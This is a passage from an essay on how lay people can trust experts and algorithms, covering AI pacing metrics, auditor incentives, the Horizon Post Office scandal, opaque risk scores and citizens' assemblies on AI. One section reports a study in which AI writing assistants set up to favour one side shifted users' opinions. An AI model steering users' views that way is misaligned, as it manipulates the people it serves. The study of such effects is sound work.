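A lay person can follow the point about GPT-4.5, but she has to trust the companies for the numbers. She also has good reason to wonder about their motives. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two equally good models each have a total score of 900 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their averages per token are 0.69 and 0.50. A crude limit on the average would therefore stop Anthropic sooner, so Anthropic would have an interest in opposing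 it even if it were a good idea. OpenAI proposed a measure that ignores one of the two main ways to improve a model. Measuring per character instead of per token would correct for the difference in tokens, but it would not fix that omission.

Goldman advises preferring the expert without an interest, but this doesn't help when both have one. It is more useful to look for points that experts concede against their own interest. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside the first stage, and he published figures that help OpenAI's competitors. Outsiders also share some of Kaplan's objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure, and conclude that a simple limit would be good but not as good as other proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity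 As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture but is still highly useful. So a novice can be fairly confident that perplexity alone is not enough.

She has much less evidence for judging whether OpenAI's curve is accurate. OpenAI admits that it tested its models on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but neither of them can rerun the test. The companies are also mainly discussing how to measure progress, but everyone who would live with the results should have a say in how much risk to accept and who decides that monitoring has improved enough to go further.

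### Auditors and advocates

Lay people who can't check an expert's claims can rely on someone who checks for them. This helps only if they have better grounds for trusting the checker than for trusting the expert, which depends in large part on who pays the checker.

A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clear evidence that auditors' terms of work affect how truthfully they report. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted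 less. A lay person who knows no statistics could still ask whether an algorithm's auditors work on similar terms.

New York City requires employers to publish an independent bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

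AI companies set the terms for outside evaluators, as METR found when Anthropic removed much of the evidence from its report. Anthropic now says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Using several organisations is sensible, because one may catch what another misses. But the public would need to know who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish.

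Advocacy groups with technical staff don't depend on the builder for money. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the Allegheny tool in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) and found value judgements in what looked like technical choices. For example, the tool gives a household the highest score of any child in it. If each child had an independent 10 percent chance of a high score, a household with four children would have a 34 percent chance. A parent with four children could understand this quickly, but she would probably never have found it by herself.

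Advocates have interests too, because they need donors and publicity, and they may prefer a scandal to a finding that a system works. Their bias matters less to a lay person than a judge's would, provided that the builder can respond and someone else can examine the same data. The more serious limit is that advocates can study only a few systems and may overlook harms to people whom no organisation represents.

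### Making experts worth trusting

Herzog (2024), in *Citizen Knowledge*, doubts that checking experts can ever be enough. Nobody could review all the value judgements in a piece of research without repeating the work. In a narrow field, the only people competent to judge an expert may be her friends and rivals. Crude performance targets can distort the work they are supposed to control. People who want to discredit experts can also disguise an attack as a demand for accountability. Herzog's example is the 2009 leak of climate researchers' emails, when critics quoted passages out of context to suggest that the researchers had manipulated data.

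Herzog therefore proposes a partnership between expert communities and democratic societies. Experts would accept a moral duty to deserve the public's trust, and colleagues would hold one another to it. The duty covers how they provide expertise, how they communicate with outsiders and how they correct epistemic injustice, such as the habit of listening to doctors but not nurses. Experts and society must both maintain the institutions that make trust reasonable. Formal rules, such as a requirement to declare conflicts of interest, remain in the background and work best when experts would be ashamed to break them.

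Partnership is a better goal than endless inspection, and it suits university scientists or nurses fairly well, but AI companies less so. Herzog says professional norms keep experts trustworthy when no strong incentives conflict with them, but researchers at competing AI companies have large salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements. Herzog also admits that talk of professional duty can be self-serving. A partnership in which one side decides what the other may see would be hard to distinguish from the dependence it was supposed to replace. For AI companies, inspection by well-paid outsiders with a right to publish probably has to come before partnership.

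### Asking an AI instead

AI itself may be able to do some of an intermediary's work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Revising one number in the United States' air quality standards took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could translate such documents into ordinary language, identify the assumptions behind a decision and let people ask questions about a huge record cheaply. Citizens could use it to read a proposed rule and draft a comment, and officials could use it to process the comments.

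For some tasks this would reduce dependence on experts. An assistant could search the Allegheny tool's technical documents and show a parent the sentence about using the highest score in the household. She would not need an expert to find it, and because she could read it herself, she would not need to trust the assistant either.

If a parent asks an AI assistant whether the county's tool is biased, she depends on the assistant instead of the county. It might describe the designers' comparison and leave out Eubanks's, and she wouldn't know. Goldman's point about agreement also applies here, because if 10,000 parents get the same answer from the same model, they have only one opinion between them, and an error in it will mislead them all. The conflict of interest can also be worse. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude whether perplexity is a good basis for limiting AI is consulting a product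 of one of the companies in the dispute.

Caputo proposes that agencies document the AI systems they use and reopen a decision process when a system changes significantly. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Judges would then need less technical knowledge, but they would depend more on the auditors. It would therefore matter a great deal whether agencies chose and paid their own auditors, as firms in Gujarat originally did, or whether auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund, as under the new arrangement tested there.

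Drafting with an AI assistant also risks changing the writer's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved towards it. An agency that received 700,000 comments written with the help of two or three assistants would struggle to tell how many people had noticed a problem for themselves.

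## Being believed when contradicting a computer

An AI assistant can help a claimant write a clear complaint, but this does her little good if the reader believes the ministry's computer instead. In the Horizon scandal, British courts accepted a computer system's records over the word of honest people hundreds of times. Horizon is accounting software that the Post Office installed in its branches in 1999 and 2000. Most of these branches are run by self-employed "subpostmasters". When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting, although much of the missing money had never existed.

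### How a shortfall became a conviction

The barrister Paul Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, describes how the Post Office handled disputes. He has represented subpostmasters, so he isn't neutral, but the High Court agreed with them on all the main points. A subpostmaster whose cash didn't match Horizon's figure couldn't dispute the figure on Horizon itself. She could ring a helpline, but she had to make up the difference, or ask for time to pay, before she could open the next day's account. If Horizon showed a surplus, the Post Office held the money and added it to its own profits if nobody explained it.

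Someone who couldn't or wouldn't pay might end up in court, where the main evidence against her came from Horizon. She could only reply that the software must be wrong. Courts assumed that a computer had worked properly unless somebody produced evidence that it hadn't. That evidence was in hundreds of thousands of error records, which the Post Office did not disclose until 2019. She knew only about her own branch, and the helpline told many callers that nobody else had the problem.

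Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, from 2005 to 2008. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £75,000. Misra said she had taken nothing and that the Horizon computer system might be at fault. Before and during her trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for records that could have shown such a fault. The Post Office handed over little data and judges rejected repeated applications for more, so her expert could only suggest ways in which such a system might go wrong. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped design Horizon, testified for the prosecution that it worked. When the defence asked how many problems Fujitsu had logged, Jenkins said he had not asked.

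The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken money. The prosecutor argued that she would have noticed a real computer fault. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months when she was eight weeks pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

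Each conviction made the next denial harder to believe. In 2012 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, told MPs that the Post Office had won every prosecution involving Horizon. This was false, but even if true it would have been little evidence that Horizon worked, because the courts had assumed that it did when they convicted people.

Subpostmasters were better able to challenge the computer evidence once they found one another. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and others recognised their own experiences in them. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, organised a campaign, and 555 people eventually sued the Post Office. As a group they could attract outside funding, pay a computer expert and force the Post Office to disclose records. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu programmer, testified that he and his colleagues had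 worked on faults that caused false discrepancies. He also testified that Fujitsu could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had publicly denied in 2015.

Mr Justice Fraser, who tried the case, found that some bugs had gone unnoticed for years, which refuted the prosecutor's argument that Misra would have spotted one. He also found that in practice subpostmasters could not have explained the shortfalls as the Post Office required. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which covered the costs of the case.

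Courts had convicted more than 900 subpostmasters and staff, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office had brought. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions, including Misra's. According to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*, the court called the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" because of the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure. Individual appeals were slow, and courts had overturned only 93 convictions by January 2024. That May, Parliament quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single Act. Scotland passed its own Act, and by February 2026 officials there had assessed 100 cases and identified 64 quashed convictions, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026).

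By 31 July 2026, the UK government had paid about £1,666 million in redress to more than 13,300 people, according to its *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Over £1 billion of this went through a scheme for people who had covered false shortfalls, most of whom had never been convicted. The main scheme for people with quashed convictions had paid £319 million.

Some cases are still open. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that June Tooby defended herself in court and explained why she thought Capture was wrong, but the judge dismissed the idea out of hand. *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) also includes his account of the Post Office's decision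 to oppose the first Capture appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case for regarding the Capture convictions as unsafe. The government is meanwhile compensating people who lost money because of Capture, and had paid them over £8.5 million by the end of July.

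### The presumption that the computer was right

English law used to be stricter about computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact stated in it only if they showed that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any faults could not have affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.

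In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule, which many lawyers found cumbersome. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the change took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume instead that a computer was operating correctly. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it worked.

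A defendant need only raise a doubt about the computer, but this is harder than it sounds because she needs evidence to do so, and in the Horizon cases the prosecutor held that evidence.

The old rule had drawbacks. In one case that reached the House of Lords in 1997, drivers who had failed a breath test argued that the machine hadn't been working properly because its clock was wrong. The judges sensibly held that a wrong clock had no bearing on how much the drivers had drunk. Lord Hoffmann remarked in the same case that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working. This is roughly true of a machine that prints gibberish, but Horizon printed neat, plausible accounts with the wrong totals.

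It is also uncertain how much section 69 would have helped Misra. Courts had held that a prosecutor could usually satisfy it by calling a witness to say that the computer worked, and Jenkins said that. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, says that its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The presumption seems to have been mainly a background assumption. Some lawyers conclude that proper disclosure would have prevented the miscarriages of justice without changing the presumption. They are probably right about Misra, but requiring prosecutors to show that their software works also gives them a reason to check its error records before the trial.

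### Fourteen false shortfalls a year

Even a much better system than Horizon would falsely implicate innocent people. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in only one set in 10,000. There would be about 14 false shortfalls among the 144,000 sets produced each year, or 216 false shortfalls over 15 years.

Even when software gets 9,999 accounts out of 10,000 right, the chance that a defendant it flags is innocent depends on how many real thefts there are. If ten subpostmasters a year steal money and the software reports every theft, it will report about 24 shortfalls, and 59 percent of the people it flags will be innocent. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury how accurate the software is, and the jurors might make the serious mistake of thinking the defendant has only a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent.

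Two shortfalls at the same branch may be hardly more suspicious than one, even though they look worse. A bug that depends on a branch's equipment or on an unusual type of transaction will tend to affect the same branch again. If false shortfalls instead occurred at random, a branch would have a 1 in 100 million chance of having them in two given months, and a jury might reasonably rule out a coincidence.

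A subpostmaster's denial changes these odds only slightly. If every innocent person and 80 percent of thieves deny the theft, a denial raises the probability of innocence from 59 to 64 percent. An error record can raise the probability far more. If the records show a relevant fault in 90 percent of false shortfalls but only 1 percent of thefts, finding one raises it from 59 to over 99 percent. Even jurors who were scrupulously fair to the defendant would therefore need the records to reach a reliable verdict.

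### Attempts to change the law

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry also put breathalyser readouts in the excluded group, even though a breathalyser calculates its result.

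The ministry stopped taking responses in April 2025 and had announced no decision by February 2026, when peers debated the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) includes the justice minister's reply. Levitt accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she pointed out that criminal courts now hear computer evidence every day, including emails, driving licence records, GP records and criminal records from the police computer. She said the courts might come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that each of these systems worked. She saw a better case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

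Her concern deserves more weight than the campaigners gave it. Delay hurts both victims and innocent defendants, and computer evidence often helps people whom others tend to disbelieve. A woman who reports a rape may depend on phone messages to show that she is telling the truth. Under the old section 69, the defence could have demanded proof that the phone worked.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, countered by asking how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to remain above the law. Chakrabarti withdrew the February amendment and returned in March with a new version, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces. The new version would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence in three situations: if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This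 largely answers the worry about a standstill, because few people dispute the contents of a text message. It would help someone like Misra less, because she had plenty of opportunity to challenge Horizon but no records to do it with. Kidron asked the minister how a defendant could make her case without proper access to the system.

Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for subpostmasters since he was an MP, said Levitt had written to him about the rules in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict authentication procedure. Arbuthnot said these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning. India is an awkward example because its courts have tens of millions of pending cases, though there are many other reasons for the backlog.

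Levitt's plan was narrower than the amendment. Arbuthnot had met her and had the impression that she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run, rather than legislation. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but said this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Kidron called the plan a quick fix and asked for a more careful review later. Chakrabarti accepted the minister's invitation to stay involved, warned that much would depend on the details of the rules and the guidance for prosecutors, and withdrew her amendment. The bill became the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) without the amendment.

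The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the rules are meant to encourage compliance with conditions that the law already imposes. One of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is that when computer output depends on information a person supplied, the information must be proved accurate. The same section expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. Rules that only enforce this section might expose a clerk's typing error but not a Horizon-style bug, which produces a wrong total from correct entries.

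Even these rules did not appear in the next set, made on 29 June. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) leave Part 20, the hearsay part where the draft rules belong, unchanged. So 17 months after the call for evidence, the government had changed neither the presumption nor the rules. American rule-makers have been cautious too. They drafted a Rule 707 that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony, but in May they revised it and put it off for further study, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) records.

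### Did prejudice convict the subpostmasters?

The subpostmasters were believed far less than they deserved, but for Fricker this is a testimonial injustice only if a hearer's prejudice caused it. Racial prejudice can't explain every case, because many of the people convicted were white, though many others came from South Asian families. There is some evidence of racism at the Post Office. It had instructed its investigators to classify suspects under racist labels, and it apologised in 2023 after campaigners obtained the document containing those instructions. The document shows what the organisation tolerated, but it doesn't explain why a particular jury disbelieved a defendant.

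Prejudice about the job may explain more. Subpostmasters handle a lot of cash for modest pay, and some Post Office staff seem to have thought that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Fricker would class this as a real but local prejudice, like that of journal referees who despise one research method. Its consequences reached beyond work, though. Beamish told the Lords about a former subpostmistress in Northumberland who had lost a thriving business and moved to a council house in the same village, where she and her husband believed everyone still thought of her as the woman who stole from the Post Office. Her conviction was overturned in 2026.

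Jurors may also have had no prejudice against subpostmasters but trusted the computer too much to believe anyone who contradicted it. This probably best explains verdicts like Misra's, in which the jury heard an engineer vouch for the system but never saw the records that would have contradicted him. An unprejudiced jury might well have convicted her on the same evidence. On Fricker's original account, that would make the verdict a terrible mistake but not a testimonial injustice. The Post Office's refusal to hand over the records was an injustice either way, because it deprived defendants of the information they needed to question the case against them.

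Some subpostmasters signed accounts they knew to be wrong because they couldn't otherwise open for business, which is false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to it so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people can suffer testimonial injustice by being believed too much, when interrogators pressure them into a confession and a court then trusts it over everything else they say. A guilty plea made to avoid prison differs somewhat from a confession made in a police cell, but the Post Office treated both the plea and the silence about Horizon that came with it as confirmation that its software worked.

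### Dutch parents and the nationality indicator

Prejudice is easier to find in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the official was not told why an application had scored highly.

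The tax authority stopped many parents' payments while it investigated, and demanded repayment of everything they had received if it found a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Debts of tens of thousands of euros were common. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and some who asked for their files received blacked-out pages. The highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

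Here somebody had decided that foreign nationality was a reason for suspicion, and the model applied that decision to every applicant. This is close to Fricker's central case, but it doesn't explain the whole affair. The nationality indicator affected whom officials checked, and a parent could in principle have satisfied a fair-minded official afterwards, but many faced officials who had already decided they were frauds. Others were harmed by the law and the way courts interpreted it. They would have gained nothing from being believed, because the authority demanded the full amount even for honest mistakes.

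The two affairs also call for different remedies. Deleting the nationality indicator would have removed one source of discrimination from the Dutch model, but Horizon had no such indicator. In both cases, people needed to see the evidence and put their case to someone with the power to correct the mistake.

### Opioid scores and the doctor's trust

The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi thinks a risk score can cause testimonial injustice even when a well-meaning person uses it. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) concerns software that many American doctors and pharmacists consult before prescribing or dispensing opioids. The software uses a patient's prescription records to score their risk of misuse or overdose. Its method is a trade secret, so neither the patient nor the doctor can see exactly how it calculates a score.

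Pozzi draws on the case of a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb. A hospital stopped giving her opioids and her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing her scores. She eventually worked out that the likely reason was the prescriptions she had collected for her sick dogs, which the database had recorded under her name.

This kind of mistake is especially harmful when the patient is in pain, because doctors can't measure pain directly and have to rely heavily on what the patient tells them. Pozzi argues that the software becomes a "marker of trustworthiness", so that a high score lowers the patient's credibility before she has said anything. If she then says she isn't an addict, it counts for little, since an addict would say the same. The score can also repeat older injustices, because a patient who has seen several doctors to find one who believes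 her will look like someone shopping for drugs in the records.

In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi describes a further problem she calls "automated hermeneutical appropriation". The software in effect determines what counts as being at risk of opioid misuse, and patients and doctors have no say. A doctor who thinks the software has mistaken cancer pain for addiction may hesitate to say so, because she could face questions if she prescribes against its advice and the patient overdoses.

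A defender of the scores could reply that opioids kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, that people with addictions sometimes lie to get the drugs, and that doctors' hunches about who is lying are often racist. A consistent score might be fairer. Trusting a test over a patient also doesn't show prejudice. When a patient says she isn't diabetic and a blood test shows that she is, the doctor is right to rely on the test.

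But doctors have checked blood tests against the disease many times, and a patient who doubts one can take another. Nobody outside the company can check the opioid scores so easily, and a patient can't get a second score from elsewhere. Pozzi is therefore persuasive about doctors who let an unexplained score settle the matter. She is less persuasive that this must be testimonial injustice in Fricker's original sense, because a doctor who has been told that the software is reliable may be mistaken without being prejudiced. If the doctor also assumes that people with high scores are addicts and that addicts always lie, the label fits well.

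### Overridden by an accurate system

These examples all involve mistakes. In *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies* (2022), the philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue that such systems can also harm people as knowers, in a way that is distinct from bias, error or a bad outcome. On this view, even an accurate system can wrong the person it overrides. When an institution lets an opaque score displace what a person says about her own life, it lowers her standing as someone whose knowledge counts. If a human expert contradicted her, she could at least ask for reasons.

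In 2016, a New York parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez, despite his excellent record of rehabilitation, after a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. The score was probably wrong. Rodríguez found that a prison official had answered one of the program's questions about him incorrectly, but he couldn't get the answer corrected. He also couldn't prove how much it mattered, because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret.

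One objection follows from Fricker's own view that hearers should match their belief to the evidence. If a system is more reliable than a person's word, trusting the system more gives that person the credibility they deserve. For example, a guilty subpostmaster exposed by an accurate system has no grounds to complain about being disbelieved.

This objection is correct about how much weight to give the system, but it leaves out the evidence a person might add. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people for fraud and is right about 900 of them, and 80 of the 100 innocent people have a document that would clear them. An official who always trusts the system will be right 900 times, while one who trusts it unless a document clears the person will be right 980 times. However accurate the system is on average, the first official ignores relevant evidence, and the 80 people can fairly say he treated them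 as having nothing worth hearing.

No real system is right every time, and an institution can't tell how often its own is wrong if it never listens to the people who contradict it. The Post Office counted every conviction as a success for Horizon, so wrongful convictions made the system's record look better. If a system were always right, a hearing would never change the result, and Symons and Alvarado would need another reason to call the override a wrong. Wielinga and Buijsman offer one, since they think people are owed a voice whether or not it improves decisions. Many people would want to be heard before losing their liberty even if the result were certain, though perhaps not before getting a parking fine.

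Listening to objections takes resources, as Levitt said about the courts, and guilty people will use some of them. It takes the fewest when somebody points to a specific error that can be checked. An official could have tested Rodríguez's objection by changing one answer on a questionnaire and running the program again.

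## Lay people and experts in citizens' assemblies

Glenn Rodríguez had to dispute his score alone, without seeing the formula or being able to question anyone about it. A citizens' assembly gives lay people better conditions. Organisers choose a group by lot and brief its members, who question experts, discuss the subject and vote on recommendations. Small assemblies are usually called citizens' juries. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) cites a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that listed 733 such processes up to 2023. Only a few have dealt with AI.

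### Three weekends in Snohomish County

In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, met to advise the county on its own use of AI. Civic Genius, part of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised the assembly. It posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and then used software to draw a representative sample of 40 people, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that Civic Genius also took about 250 letters to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address.

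Even when a lottery selects whom to invite, people decide whether to accept the invitation. Suppose a fifth of a county's residents distrust the county government and are a third as likely to accept as everyone else. They would make up about 8 percent of those who accept, so a group of 40 drawn from them would contain about three distrustful residents instead of eight. Organisers can use software to correct for age or sex because they know the county's figures for those, but they can't correct for a trait nobody has measured.

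Some people also drop out. Of the 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which helps with childcare but is below Washington State's minimum wage of $17.13.

On the first weekend, members heard from professors, people from technology companies and a former prime minister of Norway. One speaker, the head of Civic Marketplace, which sponsored the article by Barrett and Greene, told the two writers that members asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a benefit, and whether the person affected would ever know. These are good questions, and members could ask them after only a short briefing.

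Members then developed proposals in pairs, small groups and full sessions. On the last weekend they voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80 percent support. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Sanford (2026) reports in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* that a proposal that the county should not use AI to replace an entire department got 79 percent. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes, one short of the 24 it needed.

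The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should not use AI unless it is the best solution to a problem. Other recommendations were that the county tell residents when they are communicating with an AI system, audit systems according to their risk, and create an oversight board of experts, residents and staff. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that Canadian assemblies on online expression have also recommended transparency in algorithmic decisions.

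These rules are sensible, but some are so general that a system people complain about could already satisfy them. For instance, the assembly wants an employee to check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and the resident to be able to appeal. DWP's advances model meets both conditions, since staff decide every flagged request and claimants can appeal. The rule would not require anyone to tell claimants how many honest people the model flags, or to justify that number. A high voting threshold may encourage such general rules, because 24 out of 29 people can agree on a principle more easily than on a figure.

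### Accuracy against explanations

*Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British juries held in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days comparing three imaginary AI systems. The least accurate system was right 75 percent of the time and explained its decisions fully. The most accurate was right 95 percent of the time and explained nothing, and the third fell in between. Jurors chose a system for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and dealing with offenders.

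Jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for the two medical uses, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice. This distinction is reasonable. Among 1,000 patients with a suspected stroke, the system that gave no explanations would diagnose 200 more correctly, and few patients would give that up for an explanation. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve her next application, and jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume.

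The juries' task was based on the assumption that more explanation means less accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones. For example, a few readable rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the program that scored Rodríguez. If she is right, the jurors' answer about offenders was thoughtful, but a government need not choose between explanation and accuracy in that case.

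The Brussels jury that Pop Stefanija and Heyman studied also began from a contestable premise. About 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during shortages. They listed which households should get power first, which values should guide the system and what conditions would protect those values. Stories set in the future and AI-generated pictures helped them imagine the system.

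Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to design the jury, conclude that it allowed people without credentials to contribute as knowers and helped them make sense of the issue together. They also acknowledge that it narrowed the problem, discouraged other ways of knowing, and risked producing the kind of generic principles that expert committees already write. Jurors could more easily say how a rationing system should treat a household with a sick child than ask why the city should plan for shortages by building such a system at all.

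### What members learn, and from whom

The best evidence on learning comes from Deliberative Polls, which resemble assemblies but end with a private questionnaire instead of joint recommendations. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell analysed an early one in *Considered Opinions* (2002). About 300 people spent a weekend in Manchester in 1994 discussing crime. Afterwards, they answered more factual questions correctly, and the people who knew most by the end had changed their opinions most. Fishkin invented the method, so he has an interest in its success, but later polls have also found gains in knowledge.

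The only evidence from Snohomish is people's impressions. A county councillor, Jared Mead, told Barrett and Greene that members "probably know more about AI than any of the county council members". One member, Hillary Moralez, told Sanford that she had hoped to stop everything but now understood that this was "completely not an option". She had also come to see how AI could help with translation. Her change of view about translation looks like learning. Her conclusion that stopping everything was not an option may not be, because a county can decline to use AI, and whether it should was surely a fair question for the assembly.

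The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says that FIDE North America would evaluate the assembly as well as advise on its design. This gave FIDE a reason to be lenient, much as auditors in Gujarat had when factories chose their own auditors.

If members learn mainly from the speakers, whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tested part of this in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) by surveying an Australian jury that was deciding what to do about a rough road through a rainforest. Jurors' attitudes changed much more while they were receiving information and hearing witnesses than in the formal discussion that followed. The jury had only 12 members, who also talked among themselves during the first stage, so the result is suggestive at best.

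Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) that discussion changed people's opinions much more on an obscure question about sharing tax revenue than on a well-known plan to expand an airport. AI in county government is closer to the tax question. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, thinks AI suits assemblies because people don't yet have fixed views about it. Members without fixed views are more open to evidence but also easier to steer.

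None of this proves that opinions depend on which experts are chosen, since accurate information could have changed people's minds whoever presented it. A convincing test would randomly assign different panels of witnesses to similar juries and compare the votes. Agreement within a single assembly can't show whether the choice of experts mattered. Youngblood took the overlap between groups' proposals as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal, but all the groups had heard the same speakers, so Goldman's warning about experts who share a source applies to the groups too.

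### Who chooses the question and the witnesses

Iris Marion Young distinguished keeping people out of a discussion from letting them in and then ignoring them, which she called "internal exclusion". Internal exclusion can be symbolic, as when a chair greets only the important guests, or epistemic, when others dismiss what people say or give it too little weight. In an assembly, the epistemic form can involve either of Fricker's two injustices. Listeners may disbelieve a member out of prejudice, or lack the concepts to understand her.

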